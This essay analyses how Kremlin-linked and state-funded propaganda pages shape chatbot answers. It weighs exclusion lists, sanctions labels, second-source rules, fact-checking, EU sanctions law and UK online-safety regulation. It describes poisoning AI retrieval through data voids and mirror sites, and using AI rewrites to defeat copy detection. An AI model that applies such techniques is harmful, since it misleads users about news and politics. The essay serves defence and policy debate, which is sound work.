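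Israel's experience suggests the same gap between chatbot answers and public opinion. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) cites critics who say that the Hanover Institute may shape chatbot answers even as Israel's standing with Americans keeps falling. This suggests that citations in ChatGPT are a poor measure of success. The campaign may still have had an effect, since opinion might have fallen further without it.

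### Free advertising

The flyingpenguin blog accuses Demos of helping the propagandists it warns about. The blog argues that they have to convince their paymasters that their work has an effect, and a British report that "the junk works" helps them do so. Alyukov and colleagues had made a similar point about earlier research. According to the blog, they observed that Margarita Simonyan, the head of RT, cites Western studies as proof of her channel's success. The Cipher Brief quotes their warning against "the overhyped specter of Kremlin manipulation".

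The Social Design Agency's files show its staff boasting of view counts and a prime minister's denial, so they would surely also report a finding that five AI models had cited their work. They could even quote Miller's description of answers that "fulfilled the operation's objective".

This is a good argument for careful wording, but a weak one for keeping quiet. Companies can't fix answers they don't know about, and Google updated some of its answers after NPR asked about them. Publicity also changes what chatbots can find. A search for the story about human meat in Ukrainian shops used to turn up mostly the foundation and its copies, but now it can also find news articles that call the story propaganda. But most of the 50 narratives in the Demos study got no such coverage, so a chatbot that searches for them may still find little except the foundation's version.

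## What can AI companies and governments do about it?

Miller and colleagues make recommendations to government, AI companies and civil society. According to flyingpenguin, they call for lists of sites that AI systems should not use and for extending platform regulation to language models. Both mainly address retrieval, since a list stops the model from retrieving certain pages and regulation gives companies a reason to maintain the list.

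Neither would fill a gap in reliable coverage or stop anyone from publishing pages for AI systems to find. In earlier work on epistemic security, Demos (2025) recommended using media policy to support British sources of democratically important information, which could help fill that gap. It also proposed a mechanism for calling out suspected foreign influence on elections, which would make planting such pages riskier.

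### Excluding listed sites

Software can check the address of each search result against an exclusion list and drop any match before it reaches the model. Excluding the foundation's own website would be easy, because the EU sanctions entry gives its address.

GDI proposes a "dynamic" list, updated as new sites appear, and calls it a partial solution. In the trial with Claude, a list of 191 sites worked as a filter, but there is no evidence yet that it improves the answers.

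Another result from the same audit suggests that avoiding a short list of famous propaganda outlets isn't enough to protect users. GDI never saw Mistral Large read TASS, RT or Sputnik, the main Russian state sources, while Claude did read them. Yet Mistral was more likely than Claude to present a false or contested claim as true.

Copies are the main difficulty. Suppose a list catches each propaganda site with probability *c*, and a false story appears on *n* sites. If the list's misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is:

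P(at least one copy gets through) = 1 − *c*ⁿ

| Number of sites with the story | List catches 90% of sites | List catches 99% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% |

In a data void, a list that removes 29 of 30 copies of a page could leave the answer just as bad, because the remaining copy may be the only page left on the subject. On a well-covered subject, the chatbot would also have hundreds of reliable pages to draw on.

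Russian outlets have had years of practice at getting round such lists. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, describes mirror sites, identical copies of Russian state media websites at addresses that nobody has blocked yet. RT's German service used one of its mirror channels on Telegram to mock the EU's efforts. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how sanctioned material also survives as reposts on that network's sites. ISD found that most of the sanctioned Kremlin-linked media sites themselves remained accessible across Europe, according to UNITED24 Media's *Despite EU Sanctions, Kremlin Propaganda Remains Online Across Europe, Investigation Finds*.

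A company could filter by story as well as by site. With a description of the false cryptocurrency story, it could recognise a copy on a website it had never seen. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) announced guardrails that "completely" detoxify affected models. The headline's "appear" is more cautious, and NewsGuard has a product to sell. A catalogue of false stories also can't include a brand-new one. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the accusation against James Talarico the day after the video appeared.

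Filtering search results also doesn't change what a model has already learned. DFRLab is most concerned about the next generation of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their developers are the most likely to train on public web archives without rigorous filtering. Those developers would have to apply the list to their training data too.

Blocking too much is also a danger. A chatbot that can't open the foundation's pages will struggle to explain what the foundation claimed and why it is wrong, unless a fact-checker has already quoted the claim. A Russian ministry's website is also a good source for what the ministry announced. A company could let the model use listed sites as evidence of what Russia claims, but not of what happened. That would keep most of the benefit of blocking and lose less information, though it depends on the model following this rule.

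DFRLab reports that civil society groups in Ukraine publish "white lists" of media that provide accurate information, while government bodies keep lists of media with clear ties to the Kremlin. AI companies could restrict chatbots to sources on a white list when answering questions about the war. This would exclude mirror sites, but it would also exclude honest local newspapers that aren't on the list.

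### Labelling sanctioned sources

A label leaves the source in the answer and adds a warning, such as "The EU has sanctioned this organisation for information manipulation." The reader can still see what the source claimed, and the chatbot can still debunk it.

Companies can't rely on the model to add the warning. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned Russian outlets. Three produced full summaries, sometimes after finding web pages that described the outlets as sanctioned, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). They didn't consistently tell users about the sanctions. Ordinary software would do this more reliably by comparing the cited web addresses with the sanctions list and attaching the warning.

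This would have dealt with at least some of the 30.9% of answers in the Demos study that didn't flag the source, namely those that linked to the foundation's own site. An address check wouldn't catch reposts, such as the RT article that ChatGPT cited through an Azerbaijani site in ISD's test. The warning would also do little to correct Mistral's cryptocurrency answer if the text above it still presented the story as the result of a serious investigation.

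Sanctions cover only a small part of the problem. A label for sanctioned Russian organisations would not appear on the 124 reports from the Israeli-funded Hanover Institute that Wullman describes. A label for government funding may be better because it would cover those reports and tell readers something they need to know, without implying that every figure on the page is false.

### Asking for a second source

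Newspapers usually want more than one source before they print a serious accusation, and a chatbot could follow the same rule. It could rely on a hotel's own website for opening hours, but an accusation that a president's officials are draining the power grid would need confirmation from a source that established it independently.

GDI recommends a milder version, in which the chatbot may repeat an unconfirmed claim but must say that reputable outlets haven't confirmed it. Claude's answer about the village of Volnoye shows that current models can follow this rule, but neither model in the audit did so reliably.

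It is difficult to decide whether two sources are independent. The foundation's story on eight websites is still one source. Software can look for shared wording, shared servers or references to the same "investigation", then count the matching pages as one source. Propagandists can make this harder by having an AI model rewrite or translate each copy.

A strict rule against repeating unconfirmed stories would also suppress true ones. A local reporter who uncovers corruption is often the only source for weeks. So naming the source and saying that nobody else has confirmed the story is usually better than leaving the story out.

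If a search finds only weak sources, the chatbot can decline to answer. Microsoft seems to have done something like this for the queries that Bing's summaries failed on in NPR's test. But a bare refusal isn't much use to someone who has just watched a convincing video and wants to know if it's true. The chatbot would help more by explaining that the story comes only from an organisation that Prigozhin founded, and that no reliable outlet has reported it.

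Mistral's answers about Volnoye varied so much that telling the model to be careful may not be enough. A company that wants consistent behaviour would have to use separate software to check the sources before the model starts writing.

### Filling the gaps

Of these remedies, only publishing reliable pages on neglected stories deals directly with data voids. It also helps every chatbot, including those whose makers do nothing. The worked example about mining farms showed that even one fact-check can make a large difference.

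Such a page needs to contain the words people use when they ask about the story, and to exist in each language in which the story circulates. AI systems must also be able to read it, so AI companies may have to pay newspapers for access. The companies could also tell fact-checkers which questions their chatbots cannot easily answer from reliable sources, since nobody else has that information.

A fact-check meant for chatbots is less likely to spread the rumour it denies, because it doesn't need publicity to be useful. A charity could publish it on a page that a chatbot's search will find when somebody asks about the rumour.

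Checking a story takes longer than inventing one, though. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, builds AI tools that help small teams work at the scale of the internet, which may narrow the gap. Governments could also pay for more fact-checking. Like Israel, they would then be funding pages partly so that chatbots will read them. They would need to disclose the funding and leave the fact-checkers free to publish findings that embarrass the government.

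AI companies can also act against the people who plant false stories, but only when those people use their products. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, but banning an account doesn't remove a website from search results.

### What do EU sanctions forbid?

Under the EU's asset freeze on the Foundation to Battle Injustice, banks must freeze any money the foundation has in the EU, and nobody there may give it funds or "economic resources", meaning other assets it could use to obtain money, goods or services. An AI company therefore can't pay the foundation to use its articles. A free link in an answer is different because it gives the foundation publicity and perhaps some visitors, but no obvious asset.

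The EU's broadcasting ban on RT and Sputnik, which dates from March 2022, forbids companies to broadcast the listed outlets' content or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to broadcasting it, including over the internet. This is much closer to what a chatbot does when it summarises and links to an RT article. However, the ban applies only to outlets on its own list, and the asset freeze on the foundation doesn't add the foundation to that list.

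The European Commission interprets sanctions broadly. According to Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, it clarified on 14 May 2024 that companies may not host sanctioned persons' or entities' content, or make it available to EU audiences through content-sharing platforms or search engines. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* applies the prohibition to individual propagandists as well as state media. On that reading, companies whose search engines or web-searching chatbots return the foundation's pages might be breaking the law. But the Commission issued the clarification five months before the EU created the sanctions programme that now includes the foundation, and only the courts can settle what the law means.

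The Council could remove some of the doubt by imposing a broadcasting ban. Since May 2025, that same programme has allowed such bans on Russian media outlets controlled by the country's leadership. The Council would first have to show that a supposed human rights group counts as a media outlet.

RSF thinks chatbots are already defeating the purpose of the EU's ban on Russian state media. It tested them in June and August 2026, and The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that those three chatbots reproduced headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts from banned outlets. Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe provided such material only after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout, which RSF takes as proof that compliance is technically possible.

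Chatbots can refuse requests like RSF's, which asked for sanctioned outlets' news, and a simple filter on those outlets' names might be enough. But the people in Demos' scenario ask about a story without mentioning the foundation, which they may never have heard of. Meta AI's refusals don't show that it would recognise the foundation's work on somebody else's website.

Enforcement is another weak point. National authorities, not the Commission, enforce EU sanctions, and Detector Media questions how well member states do this and who monitors them.

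### The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has formally designated them. The Act doesn't make false statements illegal, but these services must assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

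Google Search and Bing have been on the Commission's list since 2023, so their AI summaries are part of services that already have these duties. X, which has Grok built in, is also on the list. ChatGPT's search feature easily has enough users to qualify. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. RSF treats OpenAI as already subject to the duty to reduce systemic risks and wants the Commission to investigate whether it is complying. RSF wants infringement proceedings against the other companies.

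Even a company with these duties doesn't have to remove every propaganda site. It could argue that labels or better ranking reduce the risk enough. The rules apply to services the public uses, so they wouldn't directly cover a developer who tests GPT-4.1 Mini through an API.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other and services that search more than one website or database. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, confirmed that this includes generative AI tools that search the web. A chatbot with live search must therefore limit its users' exposure to illegal content, but one that answers only from its training may fall outside the Act.

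Most false stories are legal in Britain, but foreign interference is a crime, and the Act requires companies to give it priority. The offence includes deceiving people on behalf of a foreign power in order to interfere in British politics or harm British interests. A company would need reasonable grounds to conclude that one of the foundation's articles met that definition. The foundation's links to the Kremlin would support that conclusion, but a story about power cuts in Ukraine is not obviously meant to interfere in British politics.

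British sanctions would not have settled the matter either, since the screening record from April 2026 doesn't show the foundation on Britain's list.

### What has the British government done?

Demos has been trying to get the government's attention for some time. In May 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether the Defending Democracy Taskforce, a cross-government group that deals with threats such as foreign interference, had assessed the implications of an earlier Demos report on epistemic security. Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2025) records the minister Dan Jarvis's reply that the technology department belonged to the taskforce and was working to "build information resilience".

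In July 2025, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the Online Safety Act doesn't deal with the way algorithms amplify false content, and they asked the government to extend online safety law explicitly to generative AI platforms. UK Parliament's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) lists the replies from the government and Ofcom, dated 17 October. Both agreed that misinformation was a serious risk, but ministers declined to make the change the committee had asked for, according to Briefly's *Government risks further harm if it fails to act on viral misinformation*.

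In its 2026 study of chatbots during the Scottish election campaign, Demos still saw a gap and recommended that the government close it. In *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce*, Perry (2026) called on the incoming prime minister to give the taskforce a bigger role in tackling bots and protecting trusted news. Perry also co-wrote *GEO for Geopolitics*, which came out three weeks later.

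### Who decides which sources to bar?

flyingpenguin calls the study's proposals a push for "state censorship". It is easy to see why somebody would worry. If most people get their information from a few chatbots, a government that can tell those chatbots what not to read has a great deal of power over public debate. People could still visit a barred site, but they might never learn that it exists. A future government could also use a list that began with invented atrocities against its critics.

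Under human rights law, a government may restrict speech only through a clear law, for a legitimate purpose, and no more than necessary. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression applies this test. *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025), by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, cites the rapporteur's 2021 report on disinformation. The EU's General Court applied a similar test in July 2022 when it upheld the broadcasting ban on RT France, partly because the ban was temporary.

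A sanctions list meets this test fairly well. The Council of the EU publishes its reasons, and a listed organisation can challenge them in court. But the process is slow. The EU sanctioned the Foundation to Battle Injustice more than four years after Prigozhin founded it, while propagandists can create a new mirror site in an afternoon.

A private group can act faster and list more sites, but it is harder to hold to account. In 2024, for example, the British opinion site UnHerd reported that GDI had put it on a list of sites for advertisers to avoid, because of its articles on transgender issues, and had refused to change the rating. Those articles are very different from made-up stories about crimes from a Russian front organisation. A list for chatbots would need much narrower criteria, such as covert control by a foreign state, and a proper way to appeal.

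Even without an official list, AI companies choose the sources for users. According to EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, Agora Digitale Transformation argued in a July 2026 study that every AI-generated news answer involves a hidden editorial choice about which sources to use. Google, OpenAI and other AI companies already rank and discard pages by rules that outsiders can't inspect. Requiring them to publish which sites they exclude, and why, would let critics challenge those decisions without letting ministers choose the sites.

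### Does the funding matter?

Will Perrin's reported funding of the study is more relevant to its proposals than to its test results, because the study recommends extending an approach he helped design. According to flyingpenguin, he managed the 2001 white paper that led to Ofcom's creation, chaired the coalition that campaigned for the Online Safety Act and advises the network now implementing it.

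That is a reason to read the proposals sceptically, and in particular to ask whether Demos considered cheaper options, such as automatic labels or more fact-checking, before turning to regulation. It isn't a reason to reject them, because exclusion lists have the same problem with copies whoever pays for the research, and the companies would have the same incentives to ignore the problem if nobody regulated them. The blog's complaint about the study's use of the word "black-lists", which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dropped in 2020, doesn't affect whether the lists would work.
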